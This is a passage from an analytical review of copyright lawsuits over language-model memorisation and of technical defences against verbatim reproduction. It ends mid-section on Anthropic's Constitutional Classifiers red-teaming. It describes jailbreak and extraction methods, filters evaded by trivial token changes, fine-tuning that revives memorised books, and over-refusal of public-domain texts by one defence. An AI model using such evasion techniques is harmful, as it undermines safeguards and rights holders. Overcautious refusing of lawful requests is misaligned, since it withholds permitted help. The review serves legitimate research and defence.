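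### Misuse or proof of storage

Developers' best argument is about market harm. In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) relies on the 2015 Google Books decision, in which a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets in search results. A searcher could reveal up to 16% of a book by combining snippets. The court still found fair use, partly because the labour of collecting scattered snippets would cost far more than buying the book. OpenAI argues that text obtained with millions of prompts is even less of a substitute for the book. It adds that the longest passage in the authors' case, from *A Game of Thrones*, also appears in the free Kindle sample.

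Rights holders can reply that Google had permanently hidden parts of every book, so no amount of searching could reveal the whole. A trained refusal has no such fixed limit. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) in the news cases, OpenAI compares the 16% with the average share of an article that the publishers' experts recovered, which was under 4.4%. This comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the 16% is a maximum, while the experts' average could include some articles that came out almost whole. The comparison would be less useful to Anthropic, since Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of two copyrighted novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

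The rights holders' best argument is that a prompt containing one sentence of a novel does not supply the next thousand words when the model reproduces them exactly. A free Kindle sample of the novel may reduce the market harm, but it doesn't affect this argument. Class Plaintiffs (2026), the authors suing OpenAI, argue that training encoded their word choice, turns of phrase and characters in the model.

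OpenAI replies that a model stores no excerpts and that training only adjusts its weights in many small steps. But it accepts in its brief that a model may encode specific sequences of words that appear often in its training data, and may continue them verbatim when given the opening words. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often this happens and whether it should legally count as a copy.

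### The "deceptive prompts" charge

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached more than 100 pages of copied passages as Exhibit J. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It accused the newspaper of paying someone to exploit a bug with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*. OpenAI also called regurgitation a "fringe" behaviour in the motion.

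The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It had explained in Exhibit J that its prompts gave ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of an article. "Deceptive" seems a poor description of that method, which involves no false claim, disguise or assigned character. OpenAI's point about ordinary use was stronger, because someone who can type the start of an article has usually found the article already. But many newspapers show everyone the opening of a paywalled article, so a reader could have the first paragraph and want the rest.

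Judge Sidney Stein let most of the case continue in April 2025. One claim was contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe, so the publishers had to show it was plausible that ChatGPT's users had copied articles. Stein found that the examples in the exhibits, together with "widely publicized" reports of copying, were enough. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so he did not decide whether the prompts were deceptive or whether ordinary users would write them.

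Stein also dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT's abridgements of its articles infringed copyright. He reasoned that two texts are not legally similar if they share only facts and ideas. That made word-for-word passages, which are easiest to obtain with prompts designed for the purpose, more useful to the news publishers. Novelists may have a stronger case against summaries because they invent their characters and plots. In October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs, as Smith describes in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*.

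A Supreme Court decision has since removed the claim that Exhibit J helped to save. *Cox v. Sony* (2026) held that contributory infringement requires intent. According to *How courts are starting to apply Cox*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the defendant actively induced the infringement or provided a service with no substantial lawful uses. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, and it would be hard to prove that a company encourages copying when it trains its models to refuse.

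The Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI in June 2026, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases. In August, Judge Stein permanently dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. He also refused to let The Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft, according to the same blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The extracted text is now mainly evidence about what the companies themselves copied.

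The sides were still fighting over Exhibit J in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind it, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it. The failed attempts would be useful evidence of how easily the model copies. A hundred copied articles from 200 attempts would suggest that copying was easy, while the same hundred from a million attempts would support OpenAI's description of copying as fringe behaviour.

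### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in California ruled on fair use in June 2025, and neither had evidence that a model had given users long passages of the plaintiffs' books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use. He also found that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not (Loeb & Loeb, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025).

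The plaintiffs in *Bartz* challenged only the copying of their books, not Claude's replies. Alsup noted that training had not led to exact copies "being provided to the public", and that the plaintiffs would have a different case if infringing text had reached users. A few months later, Ahmed and colleagues extracted whole novels from Claude. Their result doesn't contradict Alsup's finding on the evidence before him, but a future plaintiff could present very different evidence.

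Alsup also assumed, without deciding, that the trained models retained compressed copies of the books, but he found fair use anyway. Authors could therefore use contrived prompts to prove that a model has stored their work and still lose the case over training.

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Experts in the case had tried to make Meta's Llama models recite the plaintiffs' books, but none obtained more than 50 words. Chhabria concluded that people could not use Llama to "read or otherwise meaningfully access" the books. He therefore treated the adversarial tests as relevant, and they helped Meta. The result depended on which books the experts tested. A month before the ruling, Cooper and colleagues had reported that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, whose author was not a plaintiff.

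Chhabria also suggested that training would often be unlawful for a different reason. A model can help people write huge numbers of new books, which may reduce sales of the books it was trained on even if it copies none of their sentences. The plaintiffs had offered little evidence of this, so they lost. If other judges accept the theory, called market dilution, authors could show harm without extracting any text.

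### Song lyrics in California and Munich

Music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 in *Concord v. Anthropic*. They first dealt with the model's outputs through an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* describes this as a welcome assurance for the publishers that left the training data unaddressed. The agreement doesn't show that the guardrails work against jailbreak prompts or that Anthropic accepted any liability.

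The publishers also wanted an immediate order to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that she rejected their argument that they were suffering irreparable harm to their licensing market. In her view, they were asking her to define that market before any court had settled the fair use question.

In October 2025, Judge Lee let the publishers proceed with claims that Anthropic was responsible for lyrics its users obtained, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. But the publishers dropped their secondary liability claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its main brief. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues in that brief that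 the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case.

Anthropic's point about agents is serious because a publisher can't infringe its own copyright, so when its investigator asks for a lyric and gets it, there may be no infringing user. Combined with *Cox*, Anthropic's view of the prompter would leave the user as the only person liable for most copied lyrics. The publishers want Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic itself infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). If Anthropic makes the copy, it matters less who typed the request, although the company could still argue that the publishers' agents consented to it.

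Lee held a hearing on 21 October 2026 but did not rule (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude as fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a second hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November a California judge dismissed a separate claim over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend it (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

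GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Germany over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA had prompted the models with simple requests for the words of a named song, such as its chorus or next verse. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics and that the outputs were further infringements. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for analysis, did not cover keeping whole lyrics in a model.

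OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs. The judges disagreed because the prompts had not supplied the lyrics. The prompts were so simple that the court did not have to consider a claimant who needed thousands of attempts or an elaborate story to obtain the text. In such a case, its reasoning about storage might still apply, since the lyrics would be in the model either way, but its reasoning about who causes an output might not. The judgment was not final when issued. OpenAI could appeal to Munich's Higher Regional Court, and said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps.

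### Whether a memorised work is a copy

The Munich court's view of storage resembles an argument by Cooper, who later worked on the extraction studies, and the law professor James Grimmelmann. In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), they start from the US Copyright Act's definition of a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". They count a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. They argue that a disk holding a model that has memorised a text is a copy of that text, because a machine can reproduce the text from the disk.

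On this view, a model can contain a text even if nobody can find a readable page among its weights, just as a compressed music file contains a song that nobody can read from its numbers. Cooper and Grimmelmann also reject a comparison with video recorders, which copy only the programmes their owners choose to record, because a model already contains the memorised text before the user enters a prompt. A contrived prompt may still affect who is responsible for the output.

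They don't argue that a model is a copy of everything in its training data, and a copy can still be lawful under fair use.

One objection is that the prompter may supply some of the text. This is a real problem for methods such as RECAP, which uses the original book to give the model feedback, but much less of one for the Harry Potter extraction from Claude. Ahmed and colleagues supplied part of the book's opening and made 258 attempts before one continued it correctly. Picking one reply out of 258 conveys at most log₂ 258 (about 8) bits of information, roughly as much as a word or two of English. Claude then reproduced about 75,000 words of the novel. Even allowing for the researchers' choice of settings, nearly all of that text must have come from the model.

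It is also hard to decide how likely an output must be before the text counts as stored, since a model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability. A passage that appears on every attempt is clearly memorised, but there is no obvious point where a less likely passage stops being a copy. Researchers can compare how often a model produces a passage with what chance would predict, but a judge would still have to choose a threshold.

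Other objections concern the consequences of treating a model's weights as a copy. If the weights are a copy of a novel, a company that releases an open-weight model may be distributing the novel to everyone who downloads it. American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which could mean destroying a model because of a small part of its contents. These are good reasons to choose remedies carefully, but they don't show that the text is absent from the weights.

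Courts have not settled whether memorised text makes a model a copy. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy", because they did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The Munich judges had nine recognisable lyrics in front of them, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on the question.

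### The New York motions

OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news organisations moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, PPC Land reports. They want Stein to decide central questions before trial, which he can do where the important facts are not in real dispute. In both its briefs, OpenAI argues that training was fair use and that any claim over a particular output would need separate analysis.

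Three days earlier, the US Department of Justice took a similar position in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), arguing that judges must assess each use of a work separately. The department argues that training reveals nothing to the public, so the possibility of later copying should not count against it. It accepts that an output may not be fair use if a model reconstructs and distributes a protected work. It also rejects Chhabria's market dilution theory, using the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. As the department reads the theory, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published. The department did not address whether the trained weights are themselves a copy.

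Didion is a better example of learning from copying than of memorisation, because she could not have sent thousands of people a near-perfect copy of a Hemingway novel on request. The government argues more convincingly about remedies, saying that a "tiny sliver" of unusual outputs should not threaten training as a whole.

Each side separates the uses when doing so helps its case. OpenAI wants Stein to treat outputs separately from training, but to treat its downloading of pirated books as part of the same use as training. Class Plaintiffs want him to judge each act of copying independently, yet they argue that training was unfair partly because the model can generate competing books. OpenAI also cites the rarity of copied text as evidence that training was fair, so it can't easily argue that extracted text is irrelevant to that question.

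The Times argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* do not apply because the writers who sued in those cases did not show that the models' outputs competed with their work, Axios reports. The news organisations filed their opposition in October, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation thinks that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

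According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded a key study they cited. Stein's court granted OpenAI's motion to strike on 6 October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. The final replies on summary judgment were due on 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). In late November, OpenAI's page, which lists the main orders in the case, showed no decision on the summary judgment motions.

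### Whether writing a jailbreak prompt is unlawful

OpenAI accused The Times of breaking its terms of use, which is a matter of contract. A company can usually close the account of a user who breaks its terms, and might sue for damages if it could prove a loss. But the user's breach doesn't decide whether the company infringed someone's copyright. American hacking law is also hard to apply to ordinary prompts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

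Someone who uses a jailbreak prompt to obtain a protected chapter may infringe copyright by copying the chapter, though not by writing the prompt. The case for infringement is stronger if Anthropic is right that the prompter is the direct infringer. A researcher who copies the same chapter to test a safeguard has a better claim to fair use.

Section 1201 of US copyright law is different because it can apply even when nobody infringes. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. In its ordinary operation, such a measure must require people to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Descrambling an encrypted film is a typical violation.

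Stein interpreted this rule in December 2025, in a case where OpenAI was accused of circumvention. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's web crawler had ignored robots.txt files, which ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a website. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes Stein's comparison of these files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". The files do not control access, because a crawler can reach the page by disregarding the request. Stein also found that disregarding them was not circumvention.

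A system prompt that tells a model not to recite books resembles that sign, since it works only to the extent that the model follows it. An output filter is more like a fence, because it can stop the text from reaching the user. But the statute requires the filter to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and it is not obvious that a filter OpenAI installs to block passages from a novel has the novelist's authority. OpenAI owns the rights in its software, but a paying user already has permission to use it. These are arguments by analogy, and Stein did not consider jailbreak prompts. Still, the narrow reading that helped OpenAI against Ziff Davis would make it harder for a developer to accuse a prompt writer of circumvention.

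Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers seeking clearer protection requested an exemption for testing generative AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The office recognised the value of the research but found that the obstacles to it came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

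The refusal to grant an exemption left researchers without a guarantee that section 1201 would never apply to them, though it did not make jailbreak prompts illegal. Even with an exemption, a company could still have closed the researchers' accounts, because the exemption would have lifted only the statutory ban.

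## Trials of defences against reproducing protected text

In its September 2026 brief in the authors' case, OpenAI lists four defences for the models at issue, which run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. It says it removes duplicates from the training data, adjusts the training process to discourage memorisation, trains the models to refuse requests for protected text, and filters their output. OpenAI benefits in court from showing that it tries to prevent copying.

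### OpenAI's four measures

OpenAI removes repeated text from its training data because repetition makes memorisation more likely. It says it was doing this by 2019, when it worked on GPT-2, and that it began removing near-duplicates for GPT-3. For later models, it also looked for passages that recur in otherwise different documents, such as a paragraph of a novel that many reviewers quote.

During training, no excerpt repeats until the model has processed the whole collection. OpenAI also trains with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both make it harder for the model to fit the peculiarities of a single text.

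OpenAI calls its refusal training "enormously successful", based on its own internal tests. Its output filter is a fail-safe for cases where the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI tested which passages its models were most likely to reproduce and put those in the filter, so the filter can't catch a passage that the tests missed.

OpenAI cites the low rate of copying in its chat logs as evidence that the measures work, but few of the users in those logs are likely to have tried to bypass them. A better test would run the same attacks on the same model with each measure switched on and off. OpenAI gives no such comparison in the brief, but academic researchers have made similar ones, mostly with open-weight models.

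### Matching replies against stored text

The simplest output filter looks for runs of words that also appear in a stored text. Suppose the stored text is "The lighthouse keeper counted seven ships before the fog came in", and the filter blocks any run of five words from it. After the model writes the first four words, "seven" would complete a stored run, so the filter blocks it and the model writes "7" instead. Later the filter blocks "came", because "ships before the fog came" is also a stored run, and the model writes "rolled". The result, "The lighthouse keeper counted 7 ships before the fog rolled in", shares nine of its 11 words with the original but no run of five.

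In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built MemFree, a filter that blocks runs of ten tokens found in the training text. Searching all 800 gigabytes of that text before every new token would be far too slow, so they used a Bloom filter, as OpenAI does.

A Bloom filter is a long row of zeros and ones. To store a phrase, a program applies several formulas to it, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those positions to one. To check a new phrase, the program finds its positions the same way. If any of them is still zero, the phrase is not in the collection. If all of them are one, it probably is, though other phrases may have set those positions by coincidence. The filter never misses a stored phrase but occasionally blocks one that was not stored. With ten bits of storage per phrase and seven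 positions for each, it would wrongly flag about 0.8% of new phrases. Ippolito and colleagues needed only 1.6 gigabytes because they left out phrases that were rare in the training data.

The MemFree filter substantially reduced copying in the GPT-Neo family of open-weight models, but near copies still got through. In some cases the filter changed only about one token in ten. The models misspelled a word, altered the spacing or replaced "and" with "&", without any instruction to evade the filter. This happens because the next most likely token after the one the filter blocks is often a trivial variant of it.

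Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a commercial code-completion tool. Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. When the prompt was in a slightly different style, Copilot reproduced well-known code in that style and the filter missed it. Copilot's suggestions sometimes passed the filter even without such a prompt, because they had different capitalization or small mistakes.

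A filter can match text despite small differences, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they measured copying from whole books. This takes more computation per reply and may wrongly block more text.

Preventing a model from reproducing the original text can also make it invent details. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks Llama 3 for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. With the MemFree defence, the model starts almost correctly, then invents details about the Dursleys, such as their complaints about strange people next door. A reader who doesn't know the book could mistake this for the real text.

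### Looking up the work before answering

Liu and colleagues, who tested 76 jailbreak prompts on copyright limits in *SHIELD*, also designed a defence that refuses instead of altering the text. It has three parts:

1. A detector compares the request, and if necessary the reply, with a collection of protected works. It looks for matching runs of words and also uses titles and authors' names.
2. A second program looks up the copyright status of any work that the detector finds. It first checks Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and then asks a language model that can search the web.
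3. If the work is protected, the system adds examples to the prompt which show the model that it should refuse to recite the text but may summarise it or answer questions about it.

Unlike an ordinary system prompt, these instructions arrive only when they are relevant, but a jailbreak prompt could still target them.

On protected books, the defence raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49% to 100% and Llama 3's from 5% to 95%. GPT-4o's longest copied passage fell from 119 words to six. These figures combine results from direct requests and from prompts that contain only the opening of a book. Liu and colleagues tested the defence against the jailbreak prompts on only one model, Llama 3 8B.

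| Defence on Llama 3 8B, with jailbreak prompts | Refusals | Average copied run | Longest copied run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 6.6 words | 98 words |
| MemFree | 13.9% | 2.8 words | 18 words |
| SHIELD | 96.8% | 1.9 words | 8 words |

This is a good result, but the test favoured the defence. The detector's collection contained the protected works used in the test, while a real service would need to build a far larger collection and keep it up to date. The jailbreak prompts were also older than the defence, so their writers had not tried to get around it.

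The defence did not change the models' replies about public-domain works, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it causes no additional over-refusal. However, they had filled the detector's collection with protected texts, so it was unlikely to flag public-domain works such as Dickens's novels, and the trial hardly tested the copyright lookup. When they added the refusal examples to every request for a public-domain book, Llama 2 refused 64% of the time, Llama 3 96% and Mistral always. A mistaken lookup would therefore usually cause a needless refusal.

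Response time depends on when the detector runs. For requests for protected books, checking before the model replied cut the average time to 43% of normal, because a refusal is short. Checking afterwards raised it to 157%, because the model wrote a full reply and then a refusal. Requests that did not trigger the defence took about as long as before.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never encountered a particular text. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error in predicting the next token. The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, adjusts them to increase the error on the text to be forgotten. Another kind, gradient difference, tries to protect everything else by minimising

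(error on text to keep) − (error on text to forget).

Nothing in this formula limits how large the second error should become, so the training can do much more damage than necessary.

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with several other defences. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on news articles until it had memorised some of them, then applied each defence and gave the model the beginning of an article to continue. They also asked it factual questions about the articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts and a good defence should leave the model able to recall them.

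In the table, the win rate is the chance that a defence allowed less copying than another picked at random, across eight measures of similarity. The factual score measures how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The chat score comes from MT-Bench, a general test marked out of ten.

| Defence | Win rate | Factual score on the blocked articles | Chat score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
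| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 (5.7 when active) | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

R-CAD retrieves the blocked article that best matches the request, works out which words the article makes more likely, and lowers their probability. This requires running the model twice, which roughly halves its speed. R-CAD suppresses the article's facts as well as its wording, so the factual score drops sharply whenever the defence is active.

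Preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer other replies over the text it is meant to forget, had the highest win rate, but it cut the model's factual score by 30% and its chat score by about half. Gradient difference left the model barely usable, so the model may have copied less partly because it could no longer write well. Unlearning doesn't slow down the finished model, but it needs a long search for suitable training settings.

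The system prompt did surprisingly well for such a simple defence. It did less well in another test, where Wei and colleagues supplied the article itself as background material. With the larger Llama 2 70B, the system prompt won 28.4% of comparisons and MemFree 62.8%. The researchers also did not use jailbreak prompts, which often target this kind of instruction.

In these tests, the model also always chose its most likely next token, which can make unlearning look more complete than it is. If a passage the model was meant to forget still has a 1% chance of appearing when tokens are chosen partly at random, it will never appear in such a test, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearning does not make models forget when they choose tokens partly at random, as most chatbots do.

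Forgotten text can also come back after further training on harmless material, which implies that unlearning often leaves it recoverable. Earlier researchers attributed the return mainly to shared subject matter, since training on text about a novel's characters could revive forgotten passages from the novel. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes most of the effect to similar sentence structure, and suggests varying the structure of the text used for unlearning.

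### Newer decoding and training methods

A more recent defence compares the main model with a smaller one that has never trained on protected books. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, trained the smaller model only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, their method combines the two models' predictions:

p ∝ s^w × r^(1 − w),

where s is the probability that the safe model gives to a possible next token, r is the probability from the main model, and w is the weight on the safe model. The method uses the smallest w that keeps the combined prediction within a set distance of the safe one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

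Suppose only two next words are possible. The main model has memorised the passage and gives the correct word a 99% chance, while the safe model gives it 1%. With equal weights, the combined chance is 50%, so twenty such words in a row would come out correctly only about once in a million attempts. Where the two models already agree, the method changes almost nothing and saves the unused distance for later.

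He and colleagues tested this on passages from 16 protected novels, using Llama 3.1 70B as the main model. They looked at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the main model and the safe one. At these settings, 53% of the factual claims in the combined model's biographies were correct, compared with 37% for MemFree and 9% for the safe model alone. The method made Llama only about 1.1 times slower.

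The researchers did not try jailbreak prompts, and they used models without chat training. Still, the limit applies to every token however the user words the request, so a role-play story or a false claim of authority should help an attacker less than it does against a trained refusal. The method gives each reply a new allowance, which it reduces when the prompt itself looks memorised, so someone who asks for a book in hundreds of instalments would receive hundreds of allowances. The safe model must also be free of protected text, which is hard to ensure. Wei and colleagues point out that a company could license Reddit posts without knowing that some contain unauthorised copies.

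*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a method that edits the finished reply. A program finds copied quotations with a Bloom filter, has a language model rewrite them and checks again. If a quotation is still too long after several rounds, the system declines to answer. The method works with any model, but it limits only exact quotation, so a chapter paraphrased sentence by sentence could still infringe.

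*ParaPO* (2025) reports that extra training can significantly reduce word-for-word copying. It covers only models with up to eight billion parameters, and larger models usually memorise more. It also does not address copying characters or events in different words.

### Text that returned after further training

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* is a severe test of whether refusal training removes a book from a model or only stops the model from reproducing it. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a creative writing task, then tested them on books that were not part of that training. It reports that for some books, 85–90% of the words fell within a matching run of at least five words in at least one reply. The longest single run exceeded 460 words.

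Without the further training, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and it never copied more than 26 words in a row. Models further trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors, and training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well. Training on machine-written stories had little effect. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* concludes that the further training reactivated text that the models had memorised in pretraining.

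Their comparison of versions of Llama 3.1 405B supports this more directly. The version without chat training reached 92% coverage. Chat training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. The further training raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so chat training had evidently left much of the text in the weights.

Cooper's objection to counting short matches applies to most of the books. When the models were trained on one author and tested on another, coverage averaged 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. On average, then, a little under 3% of a book appeared in long runs. Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was one of the exceptions. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of it in runs of more than 50 words, so the conclusion about that book doesn't depend on short matches.

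These results show that even reliable refusals are poor evidence that a model no longer contains a book's text. They don't show that a jailbreak prompt could recover the same text, because the researchers changed the weights. OpenAI and Google sold further training of these models as a service, so a company could train one to write fiction and unintentionally weaken its copyright safeguards.

Google's output filter continued to work after the further training. Gemini often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had been about to recite a named book. A separate filter therefore has an advantage over a trained refusal, since retraining the model does not alter the filter. Google's filter blocked some replies containing text from Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, but over many attempts Gemini still reproduced 41.6% of the book in runs of more than 50 words.

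### Quotations and public-domain works

A defence that blocks more copying usually also blocks more lawful use. The clearest example is the length of matching text that triggers a filter. MemFree's limit of ten tokens blocks most quotations and even some common phrases. Copilot's limit of about 150 characters, or roughly 25 English words, would let a reviewer quote a sentence but would not stop mosaic prompts, which collect a text in small pieces. Neither MemFree nor Anchored Decoding tracks what a user has already received.

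OpenAI acknowledges that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a much-quoted public-domain text from a much-quoted protected one. A filter built from the passages that a model reproduces most readily would therefore also block public-domain works, probably including the Gettysburg Address, unless someone removed them first. OpenAI does not say in its brief whether it did this.

A lookup like SHIELD's can supply the copyright information a model lacks, but it needs to account for the user's country. SHIELD raised GPT-4o's refusals from 40% to 100% for books that are protected in some countries and free to copy in others. The lookup was for a single copyright status, with no country specified. Liu and colleagues suggest using the user's location, as Netflix does to offer different films in different places.

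Losing facts is a worse mistake than wrongly refusing to reproduce public-domain text. A user who is refused a chapter of Dickens can find it free online within a minute, but a model that can't answer questions about a news article has become less useful without protecting anything that copyright covers. By that standard, the unlearning methods that Wei and colleagues tested are a poor choice. Output filters are better, provided they still catch protected text after small changes in wording, allow short quotations and have reliable information about which works are protected.

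## Outside tests of safeguards on dangerous and explicit requests

A filter for dangerous requests has to classify text by its meaning, unlike a filter that checks for copied books. Anthropic has built filters for dangerous requests and paid outsiders to attack them. Independent testers have since compared its models with its competitors' models.

### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The "constitution" is a list of content to block and allow, separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. The list for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry.

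A model without refusal training first writes requests that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless replies. Other programs then translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, so that the training data covers many more forms of text than ordinary safety training does. The researchers add a large pool of harmless material to limit over-refusal, then fine-tune two language models as classifiers, one to check the user's request and the other to check the reply. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

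The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Towards the end of training, the researchers score it on its highest estimate so far,

p = max(q₁, q₂, …, qₜ),

where qₜ is the estimate after token t. A brief high estimate in the middle of a harmless chemistry lesson therefore counts as an error even if the estimate soon falls, because in real use the lesson would already have stopped.

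Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Under a stricter standard that required a similar level of detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

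This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with better-tuned thresholds to block questions about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and running costs rose by 23.7%. Participants in the bounty spent their thousands of hours of red teaming on the prototype and did not attack this version.

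### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

Further red teaming found universal jailbreaks for the first generation of classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the output classifier, which evaluated replies without the requests that prompted them. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the request and reply together.

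That raised the computing cost by half, so they looked for a cheap first check. As Claude processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results, which costs almost nothing because the model has already calculated the activations. In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores:

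final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares four versions. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

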